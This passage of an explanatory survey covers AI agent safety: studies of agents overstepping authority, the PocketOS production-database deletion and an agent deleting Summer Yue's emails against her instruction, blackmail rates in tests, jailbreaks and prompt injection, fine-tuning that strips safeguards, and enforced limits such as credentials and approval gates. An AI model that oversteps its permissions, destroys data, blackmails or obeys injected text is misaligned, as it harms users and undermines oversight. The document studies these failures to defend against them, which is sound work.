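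In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injections (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included a vague request, an urgent-looking item next to the one the user had mentioned, and a proper procedure with more steps than the shortcut.

In about a third of the runs, agents asked a simulated user for guidance before finishing. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. The simulated user always refused proposals that exceeded the agents' authority, so asking could plausibly help.

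But the researchers didn't control which agents asked. An agent may be more likely to ask when the limit is easy to notice, and Zhang and colleagues say that tests with real users should come before any causal claim. Even when agents asked, they went too far in one run in seven. Telling agents to consult the user first seems worth trying, but this study doesn't establish how much it would help.

### Written rules in software projects

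Many projects now keep a file of instructions for the coding agents that work on them, so researchers can measure how well agents follow written rules in real use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares such files in 268 public projects with 6,541 sets of changes that agents made there. Average compliance was 59.8% for the 2,053 instructions that a program could check.

That average doesn't describe a typical rule, because agents always followed many of the rules and never followed many others. It also doesn't isolate the effect of writing a rule down, since an agent might run the tests before submitting its work even without being told to. The instructions concern project work in general, so the average is weak evidence about safety rules.

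*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) covers rules that open-source projects set for work done with AI. Four agents opened the relevant policy file without being told to in only 12 of 347 runs, so the rules had little chance to affect what they did.

Quoting the rules to the agents helped when a rule asked for an extra step. With the disclosure rule quoted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the use of AI in 77% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 76%. Quoting hardly helped when compliance meant refusing the task. Even with the prohibition quoted word for word, three of the four agents never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused 10% of the time. The samples are small, and zero refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%. Still, the contrast makes sense, because an agent can disclose its involvement and finish the job, but it can't obey a ban without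 refusing the task.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with a deliberately trivial instruction tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. Varying the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference. The decline fits Yu and colleagues' theorem about prompts losing influence as outputs get longer, but doesn't confirm that this is the cause. The paper recommends repeating important rules during the session and checking the result with other software.

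### PocketOS and Summer Yue's inbox

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 despite written safety rules meant to prevent this, so such rules don't make a deletion impossible. The incident can't show how much they reduce the risk, because nobody knows how many destructive commands the same rules had prevented on other days, or how often the agent would have issued one without them. People also hear about deletions but not about the destructive commands that an agent didn't issue.

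The case also shows a weakness in any rule that covers a category of actions. A ban on destructive commands works only if the agent recognises a command as destructive. If the agent did think it was deleting only a test copy, it could have taken the rule seriously and still deleted the database. A credential without permission to delete would have blocked the call whatever the agent believed.

In posts on X, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described an incident in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent with broad access to its user's accounts. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. By her account, it began deleting emails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

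Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and that her instruction was lost as a result. The same instruction had worked on a smaller test inbox. Her account fits how compaction works, but it is still a user's diagnosis. To know whether the instruction was still there, one would need to see the text the model received after compaction.

If Yue is right, compaction had removed the instruction from the context before her agent acted, so the agent didn't override the instruction. Her trials on the small inbox couldn't have revealed this problem, however many she ran, unless they were long enough to trigger compaction. Software that restores the instruction after every compaction would address the problem, but it wouldn't have helped at PocketOS if the rules were still in the context when the agent made the call.

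### Why a confession is weak evidence of the cause

The agent at PocketOS wrote its confession when a user asked why it had deleted the database. By then its context contained the rules, the deletion and an accusation, which was enough for it to write a plausible confession.

If the deletion had happened only because the software picked, by chance, a token with a probability of one in 10,000, the agent would probably still have given reasons when asked, because an answer to "why did you do that?" normally contains reasons. It has no record of the probabilities from which the software drew its earlier tokens. The same confession could therefore follow from quite different causes, so it is poor evidence for any one of them.

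Even what a model writes before it acts can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira cite Anthropic research in which models used hints to reach their answers but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of cases. In their own study, a rough keyword search found that Claude had recognised the risk in its reasoning before making the forbidden call in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs. In a separate run, with software that blocked forbidden calls, Claude resolved not to help bypass security, then decided that the tools' own access controls would determine what was permitted, and requested four production passwords and keys. The software blocked the requests.

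A confession can still contain claims worth checking. If the agent says it never read the documentation, one can check the log. But questioning the agent can't measure how much the rules affected its behaviour. To measure their effect in that situation, one could restore the context as it was just before the deletion and run the model from there several thousand times, half of them with the rules removed.

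### What instructions are good for, and what they cost

A safety instruction takes minutes to write, requires no access to the model's weights, and for some models is one of the more effective measures available. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) compares a safety prompt with two filters on the model Qwen3-Next, under attacks spread over several messages. The prompt lowered the model's scores on harmful tasks by 37.3% on average across languages. A moderation service lowered them by 10.0%, and a classifier built to detect jailbreaks lowered them by 3.8% in English and less in other languages.

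An instruction can also tell an agent facts it has no other way of knowing, such as which database is live or whose approval counts. Such facts may help more than another prohibition. At PocketOS, an instruction stating that the test storage was connected to the live database might have helped more than a general warning about destructive commands, though its writer would first have needed to know about the connection.

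Developers promise fairly little in their guidance about how well instructions work. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes instruction files as context rather than enforced configuration. For users who need to block an action, it recommends a separate mechanism that runs before each tool call. Mistral has replaced its safety prompt with separate moderation tools.

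Safety instructions make agents do less legitimate work. The prompt in *Helpful to a Fault* lowered scores on harmless tasks by 5.8%. If one request in 100 were harmful and the model would otherwise complete all of them, the prompt would lose about 15 legitimate tasks for every harmful one it prevented. That trade-off could be worthwhile if the harm is a deleted production database, but not if it is a rude email. The ratio would be better for a service that attracts many attackers.

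Adding more instructions doesn't always help, as Guo and colleagues found when they repeated rules to a model that had already learned to rank its sources.

Instructions that aren't meant to affect safety can also increase harmful behaviour. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, lines encouraging tool use raised the rate of forbidden calls on legitimate requests from 1.8% to 7.7%, with no attacker involved. In the blackmail test, a prompt saying that all strategies were acceptable raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%. A developer who writes "be proactive" in a system prompt may undo some of the effect of its safety rules.

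Sometimes an instruction has the opposite of its expected effect. Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use its tools lowered its rate of forbidden calls from 79% to 50% because the model then used its tools less, which Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain. Reusing a prompt on another model without repeating the tests is therefore risky. Even with the same safety sentence, two DeepSeek models of the same generation, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, behaved very differently: one blackmailed the executive in 10% of runs and the other in 64%.

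## Whether fine-tuning removes harmful outputs

The two DeepSeek models reacted differently to the same sentence because training had left them with different weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights directly, and there are good reasons to expect it to work better than a prompt. It acts in every context, so a trained habit of asking before deleting would have survived the compaction that, by Summer Yue's account, removed her instruction. It can also teach a model things that no prompt can elicit. For example, Petrov and colleagues got a small model to sort numbers in descending order by fine-tuning it, but not with a prefix.

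However, fine-tuning can have different effects in different contexts, even though the changed weights are present in all of them. Developers train a model on some contexts and hope that the behavior carries over to the rest. The softmax argument also still applies, because the new weights give finite scores and so leave harmful outputs with a nonzero probability. The value of fine-tuning depends on how small that probability becomes, in which contexts, and how easily it rises again.

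### What reward training would ideally do

Developers do much of their fine-tuning with rewards. A reward model, usually trained on human judgements, gives each output a number r(*x*, *y*), and training raises the probability of outputs with high numbers. Training for reward alone can lead to degenerate, repetitive text. Zhao and colleagues explain that developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before, called the reference model. Training then looks for the distribution p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

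Σ p(*y* | *x*) · r(*x*, *y*) − *k* · Σ p(*y* | *x*) · log[p(*y* | *x*) / p_ref(*y* | *x*)]

Both sums run over all outputs *y*. The left sum is the average reward. The right sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the new model equals the reference model and grows as the two become more different. The number *k* sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the reference model.

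To find the best p, one can write the reward as *k* · log exp(r/*k*) and move it inside the logarithm. The quantity then becomes

*k* · log Z(*x*) − *k* · Σ p(*y* | *x*) · log[p(*y* | *x*) / p_new(*y* | *x*)]

where

p_new(*y* | *x*) = p_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(r(*x*, *y*)/*k*) / Z(*x*)

and Z(*x*) is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. The part with Z(*x*) doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p_new, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. The best possible result of the training is therefore p_new.

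The exponential of a finite number is positive, so with finite rewards, p_new(*y* | *x*) is zero only if p_ref(*y* | *x*) was already zero. Every output that was possible before training is therefore still possible after it.

Suppose the reference model produces a harmful output 1% of the time in some context, harmless outputs all get a reward 10 points higher than harmful ones, and *k* is 1. Training then divides the odds of harm by exp(10), or about 22,000. The probability of a harmful output falls from 1% to about 0.00005%, or one in 2.2 million. An agent that makes 40 such decisions a day would have about a 0.7% chance of making a harmful one within a year, and a thousand such agents would make about seven harmful decisions in that time.

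The result depends heavily on *k*. If *k* is 2, the odds of harmful output fall by a factor of only 148, which leaves a probability of about 0.007%. The result also depends on how likely the reference model was to produce harmful output. A good jailbreak might raise that probability to 99.99%, in which case the same rewards with *k* at 1 would still leave a 31% probability of harmful output.

The formula is weaker evidence than it might seem that some chance of the harmful output must always remain. In the example that started at 1%, a model that never produced the harmful output would fall short of the optimum by less than a millionth of a point of reward, so the training objective provides almost no incentive to keep that output. In a real model, the softmax is what keeps the probability from reaching exactly zero.

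### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula uses the reward, which doesn't always reflect harm. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and the reward model scores 0.9% low but scores the other 0.1% as highly as a good answer. Ideal training nearly eliminates the low-scoring outputs but leaves the others at 0.1%, so the total probability of a harmful output is about 2,000 times higher than in the earlier calculation. More training doesn't help, because the remaining harmful outputs earn as much reward as good answers.

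A real model also can't adjust each context separately, because the same weights produce the outputs in all contexts. Lowering an output's probability in one context can raise or lower it in others. And training stops after a limited number of steps, long before anyone could check that it has reached the optimum.

Training also departs from the formula for rare outputs. The formula weighs every output by its reward, but standard reinforcement learning can directly lower the probability only of outputs it samples. Zhao and colleagues point out that the probability of an unsampled output can still fall indirectly, because other outputs gain probability or because the model generalises from similar bad ones. Neither effect is certain to reach a particular rare output. If a harmful output has a probability of one in 2.2 million in a given context and training draws 100,000 samples in that context,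 there is about a 4% chance that training samples it at least once.

The RePULSe method trains a second model to find low-reward outputs that the main model is still fairly likely to write. For a prompt *x*, the second model is trained to produce each output *y* with probability proportional to p(*y* | *x*) · exp(−β · r(*x*, *y*)), where p is the main model's current distribution, r is the reward and β is a positive number. The minus sign gives more weight to outputs with lower rewards. Each training step combines ordinary reward training of the main model with a direct reduction in the probability of the outputs the second model has found. The second model also keeps training, so it can find the weaknesses that remain as the main model changes.

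In the two-token experiment, RePULSe produced swear words at a lower rate with almost no loss of average reward. Zhao and colleagues then tried it on two chat models, one with 135 million parameters that wrote up to 20 tokens and one with a billion parameters that wrote up to 100. They trained both on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the share of bad outputs. An automated attack on ten prompts also seemed to succeed less often, even though one bad answer in 1,000 samples counted as a success.

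The comparison was fairly strict on RePULSe, which needs about twice as many samples per step and so got only half as many updates of the main model. Where the models were still improving quickly, this handicapped RePULSe, and standard training with its full number of updates did better.

The evidence doesn't yet cover the low probabilities that matter in a large deployment. For the larger model, each evaluation covered 2,500 prompts with four answers each, and 10,000 answers are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. The reward model also served as the judge, so both the training and the test would have missed harmful outputs that it rated too highly. The second model is designed to produce bad outputs, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable one could do harm if somebody stole or released it.

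### A proposed floor under the rate of harm

One could hope to combine fine-tuning with a filter that catches whatever harm is left. In July 2026, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argued that this combination leaves a "harm floor". They call a training method *support-preserving* if every output with a positive probability before training has a positive probability afterwards:

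p_old(*y* | *x*) > 0 ⇒ p_new(*y* | *x*) > 0

Reward training with finite rewards meets this condition. Their proposition adds a filter that may query the model at most *q* times per prompt before selecting an output. According to the proposition, if some prompts can still lead to harmful outputs after training, there is a positive number *c*, depending on *q*, below which no such filter can bring the rate of harm.

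The theorem about training is correct, but its conclusion adds little to its assumption. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of almost every harmful output by a positive number, and concludes that the total probability of harmful outputs stays positive.

The proposition's claim about filters is too strong as it stands. A filter that answers every prompt with the same refusal makes no queries and lets no harm through, so the proposition can hold only for filters that must pass on one of the model's own answers. Even then, the guaranteed floor on the probability of harm may be tiny. A filter that draws *q* independent answers and must send one of them is forced to send a harmful one only when all *q* are harmful, which has a probability of H(*x*) to the power of *q*. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful and the filter draws 16, that probability is 10⁻³². The proposition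 does not distinguish a floor this small from one of 10%.

The experiments measure how large the remaining harm is in practice. Dutt and colleagues gave several models adversarial prompts, some about cybersecurity and some from a public collection of unsafe requests. Their simplest filter sampled up to 64 answers and picked the one with the lowest risk score, computed from keywords. Other versions also considered length, or learned a threshold for the score from repeated queries. These are the rates of harm with the simplest filter, with a calculation of how quickly they fell:

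| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries | Fall per doubling, 1 to 16 | Fall per doubling, 16 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% | 16% | 13% |

All three rates were still falling at the largest budget, as they were with the other two filters in the results table, although Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero. For the 120B model, each doubling of the budget removed 16% of the remaining harm at first and 13% later, which is too steady a decline to call a plateau. Llama's rate leveled off more clearly, but results from four budgets can't show what would happen at 1,000 queries or with a better filter.

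The labels are a bigger problem, because a program marked an answer as harmful if it contained signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions or terms for exploits, unless a strong refusal outweighed them. A harmless explanation of how to defend a website could easily contain both. If the program mislabelled 9% of harmless answers, a model that gave only harmless answers would show a "floor" of 9%. The filters also used keywords, so some of the improvement may come from choosing answers with fewer suspicious words.

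A plateau also has a simple explanation that doesn't involve a general limit. If every prompt had a 42% chance of a harmful answer and the filter recognised harm perfectly, all 16 answers would be harmful for about one prompt in a million. The observed 28% means that the filter often chose badly, or that nearly every answer to some prompts counted as harmful. Refusing would help with those prompts, but drawing more samples doesn't.

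Finally, the experiment compares filters around models that developers had already trained. It doesn't compare the models before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show how much harm fine-tuning removes or leaves. Dutt and colleagues caution against reading their floors as definitive lower bounds. The results are good evidence that simple filters leave many outputs with suspicious keywords, but weak evidence that no one can get below those floors.

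### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

Fine-tuning can make a harmful answer very unlikely without changing much of how the model would write it. The probability of an output is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so training can make the whole answer unlikely by making only its opening tokens unlikely. Suppose training lowers the chance that an answer opens with compliance from 0.9 to 0.0001, but leaves a 0.9 chance that the harmful rest follows that opening. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.00009, so the model looks safe in a test. But anything that gets the model past the opening raises the probability of the harmful answer to 0.9.

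Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changed the predictions of two open chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, mainly at the first few tokens of an answer. They compared each chat model with its base model, the version without safety training, by giving both the same 330 harmful requests together with harmful answers. At each token of the answer, they measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed, using KL divergence. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, and deep in a harmful answer the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

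The reverse experiment supports this reading. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to 2.1% with the best phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These phrases made the base models almost as safe as the safety-trained ones, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by teaching the model to begin its answers with such a phrase.

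Qi and colleagues give a plausible reason why training stops there. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reward training, a reward model scores answers generated by the model being trained, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, hardly any harmful continuations are left to penalise. This is the same sampling problem that RePULSe is meant to solve.

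Their remedy was to supply the missing examples. They built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, with up to 100 harmful tokens before the turn, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on these together with ordinary requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests with which the model complied:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
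| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for an adversarial addition to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many different sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

That is a large gain for 256 examples, and the model's win rate in ordinary chat fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But none of the rates reached zero, and the automated search still succeeded almost one time in five.

The new model also remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues raised the ordinary Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with only six update steps on 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. After fine-tuning on a dataset of conversation summaries, Llama 2 complied with 23.4% of harmful requests, although Gemma's rate hardly changed.

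The researchers reduced the damage by penalising changes to the first five tokens of an answer much more strongly than changes to later ones. With this penalty, fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it, and fine-tuning on the conversation summaries raised it to 3.2%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through a service could impose this penalty, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

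Later work suggests that models other than those two are also vulnerable to further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid safeguards that developers had added after initial training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still cites the view that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model. These sources don't establish how far into an answer the safety training of current models reaches. That would require the same token-by-token measurement on those models.

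For agents, the depth of safety training matters even without an attacker. A harmful chat reply is usually harmful from its first sentence, but an agent may issue a deletion command after several paragraphs of sensible planning, where training that mainly shaped the openings of responses would have little effect. This fits Cartagena and Teixeira's hypothesis that safety training has changed what models write to users more than which tools they call, but neither study tested the connection.

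### Erasing knowledge, or never teaching it

If fine-tuning leaves a harmful capability in place, developers can try to remove it. *Unlearning* is further training that tries to erase a model's knowledge of a subject. A common method, RMU, trains the model so that text on that subject produces random internal activity, while other text is processed as before. Developers can also use *data filtering*, which removes documents on the subject from the training data before training begins, so that the model never learns it.

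O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to compare the approaches. The unwanted subject was biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The strict filter removed every training document with two or more terms from a keyword list, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the last phase.

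On questions about the unwanted subject, the filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and somewhat better than guessing when given all the choices together. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated tests. Multiple-choice tests can overstate knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers had removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

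The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. *Circuit breaking*, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful examples, lost its effect even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores.

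Still, the attack's 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which each model was trained. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also helps only while nobody supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the context. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking prevented models from using such information, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and put the answer in its context.

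An agent with a search tool can often find the information that the filter removed, though a person with the same tool could also find it without the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this by connecting a filtered model to a specialist database for trusted users only.

Researchers also tried teaching models false facts about the subject. This didn't work and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the invented documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

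### How durable is filtering?

Removing single tokens from training data can work better than removing whole documents, because a useful document may contain just one sentence on the unwanted subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little elsewhere, apart from a small drop in biology.

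Token filtering didn't stop a model from learning to refuse medical questions, although one objection to filtering is that a model has to know about a danger to refuse it. After the same refusal training, the model with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that it had learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easier than recognising harm. The model trained with document filtering refused almost as many ordinary questions as medical ones.

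Unlearning was easier to undo than filtering. To bring the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, a much smaller advantage than one would expect from the results in *Deep Ignorance*.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give more reason for caution. They also used medicine and removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the training data. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles a model with about a billion parameters needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model:

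| Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The suppression in the last row is their own method. Every 50 training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Catching up then took about 20 times as much training as with filtering alone, compared with three times as much in their smallest model. General performance fell only a little, though the model got somewhat worse at biology.

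A novel is roughly 100,000 tokens long, which is too little text to learn medicine from, so the model probably caught up mostly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specific questions, which depend more on facts, and this may explain why its filtered models seemed so much more durable. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed, so the figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens can't be compared directly.

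Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data of Evo 2, a model of genomes, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of the capabilities that the filter was meant to limit. Filtering makes these capabilities harder to obtain, and how much harder depends on the subject, how they are measured and what data the attacker has.

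### Why filtering doesn't carry over to deleting a file

Filtering training data has worked much less well against bad behaviour than against specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. They hypothesise that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, so removing that part removes the facts, but that a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to comply from almost any text because it doesn't depend on precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

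The reasoning in *Deep Ignorance* applies even more strongly to agents that delete things, though the paper doesn't discuss them. Introductions to programming commonly include commands for deleting files and tables. If a developer removed all such text from the training data, the model couldn't write ordinary software, and the agent could still look up the commands in a manual. An agent that tidies test records also needs to delete some of them.

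An agent also doesn't learn the harmful use of a command from any particular set of documents. At PocketOS, the call was harmful because of how the storage was connected, and the training data could not have contained that fact. Filtering a subject out of the training data therefore can't stop an agent from using an ordinary command in the wrong place.

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a filtered model can still write a correct answer on the subject it never learned. But if the answer depends on 20 specialist details and the model has a one in 100 chance of guessing each, the probability of getting them all right is 10⁻⁴⁰. That makes the answer practically impossible, like the backwards chapter of *Moby-Dick*. A deletion, by contrast, depends on one choice between two familiar verbs. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to choose the wrong verb, but can't make it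 forget the word. The correct answer also stops being so unlikely for the filtered model once a search result puts the 20 details in the agent's context.

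## What makes an action impossible

Training can't remove an agent's knowledge of how to delete a database, but the deletion happens only if other software carries out the agent's request, and that software can block it. Blocking the request is an example of an enforced limit. An instruction changes how likely the model is to write a harmful command, while an enforced limit restricts what the model can write, or what happens afterward, regardless of that likelihood.

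Let *g*(*y*) equal 1 if the software carries out output *y* and 0 if it refuses. The probability that the agent actually does something harmful is then

Σ p(*y* | *x*) · h(*x*, *y*) · *g*(*y*), summed over all *y*

Prompts and fine-tuning change *p*, the probability that the model produces a given output, but the softmax keeps *p* above zero. A developer can also enforce a limit in software by setting *g*, the probability that the output is carried out, to exactly zero. If the software refuses every harmful output, the total probability of a harmful action is zero in every context, even when a jailbreak has made the model almost certain to produce a harmful command.

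But a simple check uses only the request, not the context *x*, so a developer who wants the sum to be zero has to either refuse some harmless requests too or give the check more information.

### Masks and menus

A token mask limits what the model can output as it writes. The developer supplies a grammar, which is a set of rules describing every permitted output. Before choosing each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all others to zero. Suppose the grammar requires every database command to begin with the verb for reading data. Even if an error message has raised the probability of "delete" to 99% before masking, the software can't choose it to begin a command.

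Banning single tokens leaves gaps, which a grammar avoids by defining what the model may write instead of what it may not. If the software applies the mask correctly at every step, every completed output fits the grammar.

An output that fits the grammar can still be wrong. If the model would have asked the user a question 99% of the time, but the grammar doesn't allow questions, the mask forces it to write a query anyway. If the grammar includes a free text field, such as the body of an email, the model can write anything there. The guarantee also covers only the text of a command, not its effects. In some databases, a query that looks read-only can call a stored function that changes data, and the grammar will allow that query unless it was written to exclude such calls.

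A stricter design limits the model to a fixed menu of actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service chatbot that can do only three things: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point the customer to the password settings, or point the customer to the payment settings. The model picks an item and never reads the result, so text hidden in a result can't influence it. The worst it can do is pick the wrong item, which is safe if every item is harmless for every customer. However, a customer whose problem isn't on the menu gets no help.

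### A credential that covers only the test environment

Most agents need more freedom than a menu allows, so developers limit what their credentials permit. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends giving agents narrow permissions and leaving the decision on each request to software separate from the agent. For an agent that tidies test records, this could work as follows:

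1. An administrator creates a credential, a secret string that the agent's software sends with every request. The server's records say that its holder may read, change and delete data in the test environment, and nothing else.
2. The agent misreads a configuration file, and the model writes a call that deletes the production database.
3. The agent's software sends the call, along with the credential.
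4. A gateway in front of the server intercepts the call and looks up what the credential permits.
5. The records contain no permission for production, so the gateway rejects the call and the agent receives an error message.

The production data survive regardless of the model's probabilities or system prompt, as long as the gateway covers every route to the production database and the agent can't find a more powerful credential, for instance in a forgotten file. Deleting something in the test environment must also not affect live data, as it reportedly did at PocketOS. South also warns that agents that click through a visual interface bypass the controls on programmed requests. Their limits have to apply to the account they are working in.

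The agent can still do a lot of damage within its permissions. It can delete test records that a colleague needed, or write a faulty clean-up script that somebody later runs on the production database. If it is also allowed to send email, it can email a stranger any personal data it finds in the test tables.

An agent with a valid credential can also retrieve data for someone who isn't allowed to see it. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, so a server that checks only the agent's credential will return them. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem. South proposes a credential that names both the agent and the user it is acting for, so that the server can apply the user's permissions as well.

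Narrow permissions suit an agent with a specific, limited job. South points out that if an agent is supposed to be flexible, setting its permissions in advance conflicts with keeping them to a minimum, because nobody yet knows what it will need.

### A written boundary compared with an enforced one

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, compared written boundaries with enforced ones on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In one test, the user allowed a single tool, and hostile text in a tool result asked for another. In a second test, the context included a record with another customer's secret and a comment telling the model to reveal it. The written defence put markers around the untrusted text and stated that it was only data. The enforced defences removed the forbidden tool's name, or the other customer's record, before the model read the text. Converted from rates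 to counts, the results were:

| Defence | Runs in which the model requested the forbidden tool | Runs in which it revealed the secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Removing forbidden tool names | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Removing other customers' records | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The markers helped a little in the first test and may have made things worse in the second, though chance could explain a difference of that size in 16 runs. Each enforced defence protected its own boundary but not the other.

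A result of 0 in 16 is weak evidence by itself, since it is consistent with a true rate of up to 17%. A model could also request the forbidden tool without having read its name. Alpay and Alpay therefore call for another check after the model has written its request, and they derive an upper bound on the risk that a forbidden action takes place:

*r* · (*q* + (1 − *q*) · δ)

Here *q* is the share of cases in which the forbidden name stays visible, δ is the highest chance that the model produces the name when it is hidden, and *r* is the highest share of forbidden requests that the final check misses. If *q* is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and *r* is 0.001, the risk is at most about one in 9,000. If *r* is zero, the risk is zero whatever *q* and δ are. A check that compares a tool's name with a short list can achieve this if its code is correct, but a check that relies on another model's output can't guarantee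 it.

The experiment didn't test that final check, because it counted the models' requests without carrying them out. It also looked only for exact markers, so it would have missed a paraphrased secret.

### Asking a person first

Some agents need to delete live data. In those cases, the software can hold each deletion until a person approves it. This is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction to wait, which is all Summer Yue's agent had. A person can still approve a request by mistake, but nothing irreversible happens without approval as long as the agent can't approve its own requests and the software recognises which requests are irreversible.

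In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people without a software background do this job. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. In a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and left the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones, to the participants. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

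The group using standing rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, 40%, compared with 60% for the people who decided on everything and 54% for those with a model's help. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically significant.

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw, which accounted for 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The "never" rules stopped all 31 excessive actions they covered, but participants had set only 16 such rules.

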